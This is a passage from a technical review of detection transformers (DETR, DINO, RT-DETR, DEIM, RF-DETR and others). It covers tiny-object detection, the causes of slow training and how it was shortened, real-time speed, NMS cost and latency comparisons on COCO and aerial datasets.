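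Resolution still accounts for some of this difference. When Robinson and colleagues reduced the width and height of RF-DETR's input from 640 to 576 pixels, AP_S fell by 1.1 points and AP_L by 0.1. They also tried different backbones, which divide the image into square patches and turn each into a vector. With DINOv2 and 14-pixel patches, AP_S was 35.8 and AP_L 72.3. With SigLIPv2 and 32-pixel patches, AP_S was 28.0 and AP_L 73.0, a pattern similar to the original DETR's. These backbones also differ in size and pretraining, so patch size may not be the only cause.

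### Tiny objects

Many objects in aerial photographs are far below COCO's size limit for "small". In AI-TOD-v2, 86% of objects are under 16 pixels. An object of the average size, 12.7 pixels, covers about a sixth of a position at stride 32 and two and a half positions at stride 8. Shifting its predicted box sideways by two pixels lowers the IoU to 0.73, below the threshold for AP75. The dataset has its own size classes. *Scale-Aware Relay and Scale-Adaptive Loss for Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images* (2025) lists those of the original AI-TOD as very tiny (2 to 8 pixels), tiny (8 to 16), small (16 to 32) and medium (32 to 64).

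Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reviving the Discarded High-Resolution Feature for Transformer-Based Tiny Object Detection*, compare detectors on AI-TOD-v2. DINO here is a successor to Deformable DETR and has nothing to do with the DINOv2 backbone:

| Detector | Type | AP | AP, very tiny objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | convolutional | 15.1 | 0.1 |
| Deformable DETR | transformer | 18.2 | 5.8 |
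| DetectoRS with RFLA | convolutional, adapted to tiny objects | 24.8 | 9.3 |
| DINO | transformer | 25.1 | 12.1 |
| Dome-DETR, large | transformer, adapted to tiny objects | 34.6 | 19.6 |

Deformable DETR has an AP50 of 59.7 but an AP75 of only 10.2, so it finds many of the objects but its boxes are rarely accurate. The transformers designed for tiny objects score well above their convolutional counterparts, even the more recent *CEM-FBGTinyDet* (2025), which reports an AP of 26.2.

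Even these transformers usually leave out the backbone's finest grid. Deformable attention makes computation proportional to the number of positions, but the finest grid has so many that Wang, Wu and colleagues measured an increase from 354 to 3,058 GFLOPs when they added it to DINO. The encoder's computation grew to 13 times its previous level, and the decoder's rose from 35 to 161 GFLOPs because each decoder layer applies a learned matrix to every position before sampling. Another way to save computation is to shorten the encoder. *D$^3$R-DETR* (2026), which follows the settings of the small version of Dome-DETR, has one encoder layer instead of six.

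Wang, Wu and colleagues keep the finest grid but don't use its positions as queries in the encoder. They merge it with an enlarged copy of the next coarser grid, which carries more information about what is in the image. The positions of the coarser grid then collect details from the merged one through deformable attention. The decoder can also sample from the merged grid. An extra loss during training teaches the shallow features to separate objects from background.

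This raised DINO's AP by 0.9 points and its AP on very tiny objects by 1.7, and required 408 GFLOPs. Using about the same computation on larger input images raised both scores by only 0.3. The merging step is essential. In tests on the small Dome-DETR, adding details from the raw finest grid lowered AP from 32.1 to 31.1, while adding them from the merged grid raised it to 32.7. The finest features contain many responses to background texture, so extra resolution can lower accuracy without context from coarser grids.

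Across five detectors, the average gain in AP on AI-TOD-v2 shrank from 1.5 points on very tiny objects to nothing on medium ones. The large Dome-DETR improved from 34.6 to 35.7, matching BUTR, but its processing time rose by a third, from 488 to 655 milliseconds per image on an older GPU. This 1.1-point gain is also not much larger than the difference between the starting score and the 35.1 that Zhang and colleagues reported for Dome-DETR.

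Results on other datasets are more mixed. Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR were about equal on small objects in COCO, but on the harder scenes of SODA-D, a collection of 24,828 traffic images, Faster R-CNN reached an AP of 28.9 and Deformable DETR only 19.2 with images of the same size. The large Dome-DETR reached 37.6 with smaller images. On VisDrone's validation images, the convolutional detector YOLC scored 39.6, between the large Dome-DETR (39.0) and the Dome-DETR version with the finest grid (40.6). Ordinary DINO scored 34.3. General-purpose transformers can therefore still be far behind the best convolutional detectors on tiny objects, and only specialised transformers match or beat them.

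In aerial images, ships and vehicles point in all directions, and an upright box around a slanted ship contains mostly water. *RiO-DETR* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore predicts rotated boxes and rotates deformable attention's sampling points with the object. Half of the attention heads sample along the object's predicted direction and half at right angles to it. On the aerial dataset DIOR-R, this split gave an AP50 of 74.18, compared with 73.81 when all heads followed the object's direction.

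On DOTA-1.0, another aerial dataset, their largest model reached an AP50 of 81.8, against 80.4 for a YOLO26 model of similar speed. When both models used multi-scale training and testing, the lead shrank to 0.06 points. These scores cover objects of all sizes, so they are only indirect evidence about small ones.

Medical images are very large and contain small lesions, with few objects from very few classes. *Understanding differences in applying DETR to natural and medical images* (2024) examines whether designs developed for everyday photographs, such as multi-scale grids and iterative box refinement, are still useful on mammograms. A detector tuned on COCO's cluttered scenes may use much of its computation on irrelevant parts of a mammogram with a single small lesion.

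## Why training took 500 epochs and how it was shortened

The original DETR reached 42.0 AP on COCO only after 500 epochs of training. Carion and colleagues trained it for 300 epochs in three days on 16 V100 graphics processors. At that rate, 500 epochs take five days, or about 1,900 GPU hours. Sun, Cao and colleagues report that training takes ten days or more on eight V100s, which is at least the same total. Carion and colleagues found that the last 200 epochs added 1.5 points of AP. The strengthened Faster R-CNN in their comparison trained for about 109 epochs, a long schedule for that detector.

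The difference is even larger early in training. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, Faster R-CNN reached an AP of 37.9 after 12 epochs, while DETR reached 15.5 overall and 4.3 on small objects.

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for the slow training: the decoder's cross-attention takes a long time to learn to focus on objects, the pairing of predictions with objects keeps changing, and each image supplies too few positive examples.

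### Cross-attention that focuses slowly

At the start of training, cross-attention spreads its weight almost evenly over the image. With 1,000 positions, each one gets a weight of about 0.001, so every decoder vector collects roughly the average of the whole image. This average contains little information about any single object, so training has to concentrate the weights on useful positions.

Sun, Cao and colleagues measured this concentration, which they call sparsity, with the negative entropy of the weights:

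$$\text{sparsity} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \log w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the attention weight on position $i$. Their version divides by the number of positions, which only changes the scale. The value is −6.9 when the weight is spread evenly over 1,000 positions, −2.3 when it is spread evenly over 10, and 0 when it is all on one position. On COCO's validation images, the sparsity of DETR's cross-attention rose throughout training, most clearly in the first decoder layer, and was still rising after 100 epochs. They concluded that cross-attention is the main cause of the slow training.

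The measurement alone doesn't prove this, because attention would also keep changing if something else were holding the model back. Sun, Cao and colleagues tested it more directly by removing cross-attention. Their encoder-only DETR makes one prediction at each position of the encoder's grid and keeps the Hungarian loss. It learned to detect small objects much faster than DETR but did worse on large ones, and its overall AP was about the same. Cross-attention therefore seems to delay learning on small objects in particular. The researchers suggest that the encoder-only model did worse on large objects because each one covers too many positions that could match it, or because a single grid can't handle all object sizes.

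### Pairs that keep changing

Sun, Cao and colleagues tested how much the changing pairs matter by training a new DETR on fixed pairings instead of letting it compute its own. The pairings came from a fully trained DETR with its random components switched off, so it always produced the same pairing for the same image. This technique, called matching distillation, improved AP in the first few epochs, but the advantage became insignificant after about 15. They concluded that unstable pairing explains only part of the slow training.

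Li and colleagues disagree. They compared their count of changed matches over the first 12 epochs of training DAB-DETR, a detector whose queries are boxes, with and without denoising, a training technique that bypasses the Hungarian algorithm for some queries. Denoising lowered the count and raised AP, which they take as evidence that instability is an important cause of slow training.

The distillation experiment is the better test of stability because it changes only the pairing. Denoising also gives the decoder more positive examples and starts some queries close to an object, so part of its benefit may come from those changes instead. A third experiment also suggests that stability has a limited effect. De Plaen and colleagues replaced the Hungarian algorithm with a smoother method whose matches change less between epochs. DETR learned faster on Color Boxes, a synthetic dataset, but they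 saw no speedup on COCO or with Deformable DETR.

Still, the two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that the pairing is unstable mainly in the early epochs, and neither experiment ran for more than 25 epochs, compared with 500 in the original schedule.

### Few positive examples

In *DEIM*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained RT-DETRv2, the second version of the real-time detector RT-DETR, with the Hungarian algorithm and with SimOTA, a one-to-many assignment rule from the YOLO family. They counted the positive examples that each image supplied. Most images supplied fewer than 10 with the Hungarian algorithm, while many supplied far more with SimOTA, sometimes over 80.

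Many of the matches are also poor. With so few queries, the nearest one may be far from the object, but the Hungarian algorithm must still pair every object with a prediction. If the prediction paired with a horse mostly covers background, training teaches the detector to label that background as a horse.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Matching, Less Forgetting*, measured how often this happens in a Deformable DETR that had learned 70 of COCO's classes and was learning 10 more. After 40 epochs of the second stage, 37.6% of the matches for the new classes had an IoU below 0.7, compared with 5.7% for the old ones. They propose leaving an object unmatched when no prediction overlaps it enough. The rates may differ in ordinary training, since they studied how detectors forget old classes.

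### How the explanations compare

Positive examples are scarce, but counting them doesn't show that scarcity slows training. Detectors that change only one of the suspected causes give better evidence.

Deformable DETR changed the attention but kept one-to-one matching. After 50 epochs, it scored 7.6 AP points higher than a DETR-DC5 with the same loss and number of queries. Attention, together with the finer grids that deformable attention makes practical, therefore accounts for a large part of the delay. DETA kept Deformable DETR's architecture but changed how predictions are assigned to objects, and gained 2.5 points on the same schedule. Having few positives therefore still does some harm after the attention problem is largely solved, but the effect is smaller than that of attention.

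The causes also make one another worse. Unfocused attention produces poor boxes, and poor boxes have similar matching costs, so a small update can change which box is matched to an object. Because each object has only one positive, each change replaces its only training example. This helps explain why fixes for different causes all shortened training.

### Queries tied to a place

The original DETR adds position vectors to content vectors, which is why the dot product in its cross-attention has four terms. Conditional DETR, the detector by Meng and colleagues, joins the vectors end to end instead, and only two of the terms remain:

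$$c \cdot f + o \cdot p$$

The first term compares content (the decoder vector $c$ and the image feature $f$), and the second compares position (the object query $o$ and the position encoding $p$). The position part comes from the current decoder vector and a reference point in the image, so an attention head can attend to one edge of the object. After 50 epochs with a ResNet-50 backbone, Conditional DETR reached 40.9 AP, against 34.9 for the original DETR.

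DAB-DETR makes each query a box, $(x, y, w, h)$. The box's centre determines where cross-attention is centred, and its width and height determine how far the attention spreads. Each decoder layer corrects the box, as in Deformable DETR's box refinement. For example, if a query starts as (0.40, 0.50, 0.30, 0.30) and a layer outputs the correction (+0.06, −0.01, −0.05, −0.08), the next layer starts from (0.46, 0.49, 0.25, 0.22).

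After 50 epochs, DAB-DETR reached 42.2 AP, about the same as DETR after 500. A version with the finer DC5 grid reached 38.0 after 12 epochs, level with Faster R-CNN. The boxes DAB-DETR uses as queries resemble the anchors DETR was designed to remove, but DAB-DETR learns them and needs only 300.

Queries can also start from another detector's output. *DEYO* (Ouyang, 2022) used a trained YOLOv5 to supply 100 boxes and their classes to a DETR-type decoder. The detector reached 40.6 AP after its first epoch and 50.6 after 12. These epoch counts understate the total training because they exclude the training of the YOLOv5 model.

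### Denoising

In denoising, Li and colleagues give the decoder extra queries during training, made from the real objects with some random errors added. Training teaches the decoder to recover the originals. The method, DN-DETR, builds on DAB-DETR, whose queries are already boxes. The steps below use a horse whose box is centred at (0.5, 0.5) with sides of 0.2:

1. Shift the centre by a random amount, at most 0.4 times half the box's width or height. For the horse, the limit is 0.04 in each direction. Suppose the shift is 0.03 to the right and 0.02 upwards, so the centre moves to (0.53, 0.48).
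2. Choose a random width and height between 0.6 and 1.4 times the originals, here between 0.12 and 0.28. Suppose they come out as 0.24 and 0.16.
3. With a probability of 20%, replace the label with another class, for example "cow".
4. Give the box (0.53, 0.48, 0.24, 0.16) and its label to the decoder as a query.
5. Compute the loss against the original box and the label "horse".

The jittered box has an IoU of 0.63 with the real box. If the decoder returned it unchanged, the L1 distance would be 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.13 and the GIoU loss would be 0.41. DETR weights these by 5 and 2, so the box loss would be 0.65 + 0.81 = 1.46. To bring the loss to zero, the decoder has to output the correction (−0.03, +0.02, −0.04, +0.04).

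Denoising queries don't need the Hungarian algorithm, because each one's target is known in advance and stays the same from epoch to epoch. Their boxes also need only small corrections, so the decoder can learn to adjust boxes that are already close to an object before the ordinary queries have learned to find objects. Li and colleagues found that the ordinary queries also ended up closer to the objects they matched.

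During training, the decoder receives several jittered copies of each image's set of objects, called denoising groups. With seven objects and five groups, it gets 35 denoising queries in addition to its 300 ordinary ones. An attention mask stops the ordinary queries from attending to the denoising queries, and stops the groups from attending to one another. Without the mask, the ordinary queries could copy the answers during training, but those answers are missing when the detector is in use. In a test with one group, AP was 43.4 with the mask, 24.0 without it, and 42.2 when training without denoising.

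Box noise alone raised AP from 42.2 to 43.0, adding label noise raised it to 43.4, and using five groups instead of one raised it to 44.1. The extra queries increased training computation only from 94.4 to 94.6 GFLOPs, and the detector doesn't use them after training.

Denoising helps more in short schedules. After 12 epochs with the DC5 grid, it raised AP from 38.0 to 41.7, and with the learning rate still at its initial value, DN-DETR reached 40 AP in 20 epochs instead of 40 epochs. Denoising also raised the original DETR's AP after 300 epochs from 40.6 to 42.6, but Faster R-CNN gained only 0.5 points. This fits Li and colleagues' explanation that denoising stabilises Hungarian matching, which Faster R-CNN doesn't use.

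DINO combines box queries, deformable attention and starting boxes from the encoder with a modified form of denoising, called contrastive denoising. It adds more heavily distorted copies of each object's box and trains the decoder to output "no object" for them, which teaches it to reject boxes that are near an object but not near enough. With a ResNet-50 backbone, DINO reached an AP of 49.0 after 12 epochs and 50.9 after 36.

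Most of the improvement since 2020 over the original DETR's 15.5 came from changes other than denoising. In Li and colleagues' comparison, DINO reached 46.0 after 12 epochs without denoising and 47.4 with ordinary denoising.

### Class scores that depend on the box

Denoising does not change how ordinary queries are matched to objects. *Detection Transformer with Stable Matching* instead changes the loss and the matching cost to remove one reason why query-object pairs switch.

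Suppose prediction A has an IoU of 0.8 with a horse but a "horse" score of only 0.3, while prediction B has an IoU of 0.4 and a score of 0.7. Either may be matched to the horse. The usual classification loss moves the matched prediction's score towards 1 and the other's towards 0, so if B is matched early, it becomes more likely to be matched again, even though A has the better box. Because a random difference can decide the match, the same situation can push training in opposite directions at different times.

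The proposed loss replaces the target of 1 with the square of the IoU, apart from a rescaling step. A's target is then 0.64 and B's is 0.16. If A is matched, its score rises from 0.3 towards 0.64. If B is matched, its score falls from 0.7 towards 0.16. Either change makes A, the better box, more likely to be matched next time.

The matching cost changes too. It multiplies each class score by a factor that depends on GIoU, so a badly placed box counts as less confident. According to the paper, the cost can't reuse the new loss because a prediction with a low score and a low IoU would be close to its target and so get a low matching cost.

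Adding these changes to DINO raised its AP by 1.4 points to 50.4 after 12 epochs of training, and by 1.1 points to 51.5 after 24. The detector also mixes backbone features into the encoder's output, so not all of the gain comes from the matching.

### Extra positives during training

Only the predictions that the finished detector outputs need one-to-one matching. Several detection transformers therefore add a one-to-many branch during training and discard it afterwards, as YOLOv10 does.

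Group DETR gives the decoder several groups of queries and runs the Hungarian algorithm separately in each. With $K$ groups, every object gets $K$ positive examples, one per group. Self-attention runs only within each group, so the queries in a group still learn to avoid duplicating each other's predictions. After training, the detector keeps one group.

H-DETR, the detector in *DETRs with Hybrid Matching* (2022), keeps an ordinary group of queries with one-to-one matching. According to Jocher and colleagues, training also includes an auxiliary one-to-many assignment, but the finished detector uses only the one-to-one part. Co-DETR instead adds extra supervision to the encoder. During training, auxiliary heads make predictions from the encoder's features, using the one-to-many matching rules of detectors such as Faster R-CNN and FCOS. This gives the encoder many more examples for learning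 to distinguish objects from their surroundings.

With Group DETR's method, DAB-DETR with the DC5 grid reached an AP of 41.9 after 12 epochs, compared with 38.0 for Li and colleagues' version without groups. Adding denoising raised AP to 44.5. Group DETR already supplies extra positives, so denoising should have added little if it helped only by supplying more of them. The gain is some evidence that denoising also helps in another way.

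*Bridging Object Detection and Segmentation with Polygon Detection Transformers* (2026) uses a one-to-many branch to shorten the training of Poly-DETR, a detector that outlines objects with polygons. Both this branch and the one-to-one branch train the part of the network that predicts the outlines. The one-to-many branch cut training from 50 to 12 epochs in the short schedule and from 150 to 36 in the long one, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points.

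Huang, Lu and colleagues point out that extra groups and heads require more decoder computation in each training epoch, and they looked for a way to add positives without it.

### More objects in each image

DEIM, a training method by Huang, Lu and colleagues, keeps one-to-one matching and increases the number of objects per image. It uses two established forms of data augmentation. Mosaic combines four training images into one, and mixup overlays two. If each image contains seven objects, a mosaic of four can supply up to 28 positive examples, each matched to a single prediction. Huang, Lu and colleagues call this dense one-to-one matching. They leave it off for the first four epochs, so that attention can learn from simpler images, and stop it about halfway through training.

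More objects also mean more poor matches, because the queries tend to cluster around the most prominent objects. RT-DETR's classification loss, the varifocal loss, has little effect on such matches. DEIM replaces it with a matchability-aware loss. For a matched prediction with score $p$ and IoU $q$, the two losses are:

$$\text{VFL} = -q\left[q\log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\right]$$

$$\text{MAL} = -q^{\gamma}\log p - (1-q^{\gamma})\log(1-p)$$

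A $\gamma$ of 1.5 worked best in the tests. For a prediction with a score of 0.8 but an IoU of only 0.05, the varifocal loss is 0.08 and the new loss is 1.59, so training corrects the misplaced confidence much more strongly. If the IoU is 0.95, the varifocal loss is 0.28 and the new loss is 0.33, so training treats good matches about the same as before. The new loss uses a power of the IoU as the target for the class score, as does the loss in *Detection Transformer with Stable Matching*.

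RT-DETRv2 with a ResNet-50 backbone originally reached 53.4 AP after 72 epochs. With dense matching it reached 53.6 after 36 epochs, and the new loss raised this to 53.9. Training for 60 epochs raised it to 54.3 and took about 71 hours on a single RTX 4090, compared with 85 hours for the original schedule. The paper's abstract reports 53.2 AP after one day of training, or about 24 epochs, but the highest result in its detailed tests with this backbone is 52.5 after 24 epochs.

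The benefit may not come entirely from the extra positives. In the supplement to *DEIM* (2025), raising the average number of objects per image from about 10 to 25 increased AP after 24 epochs from 51.7 to 52.5, but raising it to 50 gave 52.2. The method also lowered AP on the training images from 65.1 to 64.8 while raising it on the validation images from 53.4 to 54.3. This suggests less overfitting, the usual benefit of data augmentation.

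Results on CrowdHuman give a similar indication. DEIM raised the AP of D-FINE-L, another real-time detector, by 1.5 points on CrowdHuman and 0.7 on COCO, even though CrowdHuman images are already full of people and adding more should help less there.

RT-DETRv2 reached 51.7 after 24 epochs without dense matching, more than DINO reached after 36. Earlier improvements had therefore already shortened the schedule before DEIM shortened it further.

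### What a strong model costs now

The table below shows this development on COCO. All models except the one in the last row use a ResNet-50 backbone. The scores up to 2024 are historical and well below those of current detectors.

| Detector | Year | Epochs | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 2020 | 500 | 42.0 |
| Conditional DETR | 2021 | 50 | 40.9 |
| DAB-DETR | 2022 | 50 | 42.2 |
| DN-DETR | 2022 | 50 | 44.1 |
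| DINO | 2022 | 36 | 50.9 |
| RT-DETRv2 | 2024 | 72 | 53.4 |
| RT-DETRv2 with DEIM | 2024 | 60 | 54.3 |
| DEIMv2-X | 2025 | 50 | 57.8 |

*Real-Time Object Detection Meets DINOv3* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) presents DEIMv2, which adds a third way to increase the number of objects by copying objects without their backgrounds and blending them into other images. The largest DEIMv2 model trains for 50 epochs on COCO. The next sizes down train for 60, 90 and 120 epochs, and the three smallest for 468, so short schedules are now mostly used for large models.

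By this measure, detection transformers no longer train slowly. In the comparison by Huang, Hou and colleagues, the convolutional YOLO11-X trained for 500 epochs and reached 54.7 AP, and YOLOv12-X trained for 600 and reached 55.7. But the number of epochs is an imperfect measure of training time, because the time per epoch varies and earlier pretraining isn't counted. The drop from about 1,900 GPU hours for DETR to 71 for RT-DETRv2 with DEIM is partly due to faster hardware, since DETR was trained on V100s and RT-DETRv2 on the much newer 4090.

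### Small datasets and pretraining

Many practical datasets have only a few thousand training images, far fewer than COCO. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Data-Efficient Detection Transformers*, found that most detection transformers of the time lost much of their accuracy on small datasets such as Cityscapes, which has about 3,000 training images of street scenes. To find out why, they started from a convolutional detector that copes well with little data and changed it step by step into DETR. The most important factor was whether the detector samples a few features from a local area of the image, as Faster R-CNN does for each proposed region.

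This supports the cross-attention explanation. A decoder that can attend to the whole image has to learn where to look from examples, and a small dataset has fewer of them. Wang and colleagues changed which image features the cross-attention can use and added labels to increase the supervision from each image. These changes improved detectors on both small datasets and COCO.

The thesis *Towards Few-Annotation Learning in Computer Vision* (2023) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It cites strong results for transformer detectors compared with convolutional ones when annotations are scarce, and reports the same in its own experiments. The two findings are compatible because a detector with few annotated images can still learn from pretraining or unlabelled images.

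The original DETR had a pretrained backbone, but its transformer started from random weights. Pretraining the complete detector on Objects365 makes a larger difference. In experiments by Huang, Lu and colleagues, D-FINE-X reached 55.8 AP after 72 epochs on COCO alone, and 59.3 AP after pretraining on Objects365 and 32 epochs on COCO. DEIM's training method raised the score by 0.7 points without Objects365 but only 0.2 with it, using fewer epochs in both cases. Improved matching seems to matter less once the detector has been trained on many objects.

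DEIMv2's larger models use better backbones, based on DINOv3, which learned general image features from a very large collection of images. DEIMv2-X scores 1.3 AP points higher than the earlier DEIM version of D-FINE-X, with 50 million weights instead of 62 million. Almost all of the improvement is on medium and large objects. AP on large objects (AP_L) rose from 74.2 to 75.9, while AP on small objects (AP_S) rose only from 38.8 to 39.2. Huang, Hou and colleagues attribute the small gain on small objects to DINOv3's limited ability to represent fine detail.

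## Speed on real hardware and results outside COCO

Shorter training did not make the finished detectors any faster. On a T4, a modest Nvidia data-centre GPU, DINO with a ResNet-50 backbone processes about 5 images per second, while a video camera typically delivers about 30. *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection* (Zhao, Lv and colleagues, 2023) introduced Baidu's RT-DETR, which reaches 108 images per second with the same GPU and backbone and has an AP of 53.1 against DINO's 50.9. Part of this 21-fold speedup comes from RT-DETR's smaller input images, which measure 640 by 640 pixels against DINO's 800 by 1,333, or 2.6 times fewer pixels.

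### RT-DETR's encoder

Deformable attention made the encoder's computation proportional to the number of positions, but using several grids makes that number large. For a 640-by-640 image, the grids with strides of 8, 16 and 32 have 6,400, 1,600 and 400 positions. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that the encoder accounts for 49% of Deformable DETR's computation but only 11% of its AP.

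Such an encoder does two jobs at once: it relates positions within each grid, and it passes information between grids. RT-DETR splits them up:

1. Ordinary self-attention runs only on the coarsest grid. With 400 positions, each head computes 160,000 weights. On the finest grid it would compute 41 million.
2. Convolutions combine the three grids, first from coarse to fine, as in a feature pyramid, and then back from fine to coarse.

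The argument for leaving the finer grids out of the attention step is that they carry little information about what the objects are, and that the backbone computes the coarse grid from them anyway. Zhao and colleagues tested this by putting different encoders into the same detector and training each version on a short schedule:

| Encoder | AP | Latency (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 7.2 |
| Attention within each grid | 44.9 | 11.1 |
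| Attention within and across grids | 45.6 | 13.3 |
| Attention within each grid, convolutions across grids | 46.4 | 12.2 |
| Attention within the coarsest grid only, convolutions across grids | 46.8 | 7.9 |
| The same with stronger convolutional blocks (RT-DETR) | 47.9 | 9.3 |

In RT-DETR, dropping attention on the two finer grids cut latency, the time the detector takes to process one image, by 4.3 ms and slightly raised AP. The final encoder adds 4.9 AP points and 2.1 ms compared with a detector without one. RT-DETR thus brings back something like the feature pyramid, which Deformable DETR worked without.

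RT-DETR also changes how the decoder gets its 300 starting queries. Earlier two-stage designs took the encoder positions with the highest class scores, but a position can have a high score for "horse" and still predict a poor box. RT-DETR measures the gap between a position's predicted localisation quality $\mathcal{P}$ and its class prediction $\mathcal{C}$, and makes this gap part of the training loss:

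$$\mathcal{U}(\hat{X}) = \lVert \mathcal{P}(\hat{X}) - \mathcal{C}(\hat{X}) \rVert$$

Training therefore favours positions where both the class score and the box are good. This raised AP from 47.9 to 48.7. The share of selected positions with both a class score and an IoU above 0.5 rose from 0.30% to 0.67%, or from about one of the 300 queries to about two, so the decoder still has to do most of the work of scoring and locating objects.

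Because every decoder layer has its own loss during training, a user can also remove layers from a trained RT-DETR. Removing the last of its six layers lowers AP from 53.1 to 53.0 and latency from 9.3 to 8.8 ms. With only three layers, AP is 52.4 and latency is 7.9 ms.

### How long NMS takes

A detector without NMS has a speed advantage only if NMS takes a noticeable amount of time. The one-to-many head of YOLO26 outputs 8,400 boxes for a 640-pixel image, one for each position in the three grids. Before NMS compares any boxes, a confidence threshold discards the low-scoring ones. Zhao and colleagues varied both thresholds for YOLOv8 on a T4:

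| Confidence threshold | IoU threshold | AP | NMS time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 52.1 | 2.24 |
| 0.001 | 0.7 | 52.9 | 2.36 |
| 0.001 | 0.8 | 52.8 | 2.46 |
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 52.4 | 1.73 |
| 0.05 | 0.7 | 51.2 | 1.06 |

The confidence threshold matters much more than the IoU threshold. Raising it to 0.05 cuts NMS time by more than half but lowers AP by 1.7 points. At the setting with the best AP, NMS takes 2.36 ms, about a quarter of RT-DETR's total latency. These times exclude the filtering and sorting around the central NMS step. They also vary by image, since crowded scenes leave more boxes to compare. NMS takes longer for detectors with anchors, because those in the test produced three times as many boxes as those without.

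Zhao and colleagues then timed complete detectors, including NMS. YOLOv8-L processed 71 images per second at an AP of 52.9, while RT-DETR processed 108. YOLOv8-L was slightly better on small objects, with an AP_S of 35.3 against RT-DETR's 34.8.

### What later detectors changed

LW-DETR (2024) replaced the convolutional backbone with a small vision transformer. To save computation, 6 of its 10 layers restrict attention to separate windows of the image, and the other four connect the windows.

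D-FINE (2024) kept RT-DETR's general design but changed how the detector predicts boxes. According to the survey *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), it refines probability distributions step by step instead of predicting fixed coordinates. For each side of a box, the network assigns probabilities to a row of possible distances, called bins, and the weighted average gives that side's position. If bins 4, 5 and 6 get probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the distance is 4.9 bins. Each decoder layer adjusts the previous layer's probabilities.

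Earlier YOLO models predicted the distance from a starting point to each box edge as a distribution over 16 bins. Jocher and colleagues removed the bins in YOLO26 because they enlarge the output head and limit the size of a box. At stride 32, the last bin is 15 × 32 = 480 pixels from the starting point, so a box can be at most 960 pixels wide. On 1,280-pixel images, a YOLO26 model trained without the bins gained 2.2 points on large objects.

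RF-DETR adapts LW-DETR to use the DINOv2 backbone and automates the choice of model size. At every training step, Robinson and colleagues pick a random image resolution, patch size and number of attention windows, so that one set of weights works in many configurations. After training, they test 6,468 configurations, which also differ in the number of decoder layers and queries, and keep the most accurate at each speed. Training takes two to four times as long as training a single ordinary model, and they estimate that the search takes about 10,000 GPU hours on T4s.

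Most of the accuracy gain comes from the DINOv2 backbone and additional pretraining. A gentler training recipe lowered LW-DETR's AP from 52.6 to 51.6, the new backbone raised it to 53.6, and more pretraining on Objects365 raised it to 54.3. Training on random configurations added only 0.3 points. The search then found a version that was equally accurate and slightly faster, at 4.4 ms instead of 4.7 ms.

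Several models from 2026 concentrate on the backbone. Huang, Kane and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Real-Time Detection Transformer with Efficient Encoder Design*, found that RT-DETRv2-L owed 1.8 of its 53.4 AP points to a backbone pretrained on about five million images, four million of which are not public. Their own detector, Le-DETR, combines convolutions with attention among neighbouring positions. Its L version reached 54.3 AP after pretraining on only the one million public images of ImageNet. The backbone of ECDet, the detector in *EdgeCrafter* (2026), is a small vision transformer trained to imitate the features of the much larger DINOv3. GTR (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also learns from a DINOv3 model, but its backbone replaces softmax attention with a recurrent calculation, so its computation grows only in proportion to the number of positions. Each layer scans the image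 in one direction, and successive layers cycle through four directions.

### Accuracy at a given speed in late 2026

Feng and colleagues, who work mainly at the ride-hailing company Didi and at Intellindust, timed four families of detectors on one RTX 4090 in September 2026:

| Detector | Small: AP / ms | Medium: AP / ms | Large: AP / ms | Extra large: AP / ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26 | 47.8 / 0.96 | 52.5 / 1.47 | 54.3 / 1.97 | 56.9 / 3.09 |
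| RF-DETR | 52.9 / 1.30 | 54.7 / 1.43 | 56.5 / 1.97 | 58.6 / 3.24 |
| ECDet | 51.7 / 1.65 | 54.3 / 2.10 | 57.0 / 2.73 | 57.9 / 3.02 |
| GTR | 53.6 / 1.23 | 57.3 / 1.46 | 58.9 / 1.91 | 59.4 / 2.12 |

GTR is the most accurate at every size, and RF-DETR beats YOLO26 at roughly equal speed from the medium size up. The small YOLO26 is the fastest model in the table but scores 5 to 6 points lower than RF-DETR and GTR. GTR's lead over ECDet depends on detector pretraining on Objects365, which ECDet's scores don't include. Without it, the medium GTR scores 54.0, slightly below ECDet, although it is still about 30% faster.

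Jocher and colleagues, whose company Ultralytics sells licences for its YOLO models, are more favourable to YOLO26 and report that it has the strongest trade-off between accuracy and speed from the medium size upwards. Their headline range of 40.9 to 57.5 AP is for the branch that needs NMS, while the default NMS-free branch scores 40.1 to 56.9. They list only one GPU latency for each size, not one for each branch. Even with the higher of its two AP scores, the medium model (53.1 AP at 4.7 ms on a T4) is slower and less accurate than RF-DETR, which Robinson and colleagues measured at 54.7 AP and 4.4 ms. Robinson's group works at Roboflow, which sells computer-vision software and so also has an interest in the result.

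The largest RF-DETR has the highest COCO score in these comparisons, 61.8, and takes 98 ms per image on a T4. The next size down scores 60.1 in 17.2 ms, so the extra 1.7 points take nearly six times as long. The gain is concentrated on small objects, where AP_S rises from 43.2 to 47.5, while AP_L falls slightly. The comparisons cover detectors built for speed, and much larger models also compete on COCO, so 61.8 is not the overall record.

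### Why published latencies disagree

The D-FINE paper lists LW-DETR as 25% faster than LW-DETR's own paper does. Robinson and colleagues attribute the difference to power throttling, in which a GPU slows down when it overheats or draws too much power. They recommend pausing for 200 ms between images so that the GPU can recover.

Their own measurements suggest that throttling explains only part of the difference. Adding the pauses changed the latency of six medium-sized detectors by at most 0.3 ms, or about 6%. Software settings had a larger effect. LW-DETR took 4.4 ms in their tests, 21% less than the 5.6 ms they list as its reported latency. They used CUDA graphs, which queue all of the GPU's operations in advance, and found that this speeds up LW-DETR but not D-FINE. Compiling the same file twice can also change the measured latency by 0.1 ms.

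The choice of software can matter almost as much as the GPU. The medium D-FINE takes 5.4 ms on a T4 when optimised with TensorRT, Nvidia's tool for compiling trained networks. In the Le-DETR comparison, which used plain PyTorch, it took 4.39 ms on an RTX 4090, a far more powerful GPU. Latencies from two papers are therefore comparable only if the hardware, software and settings all match.

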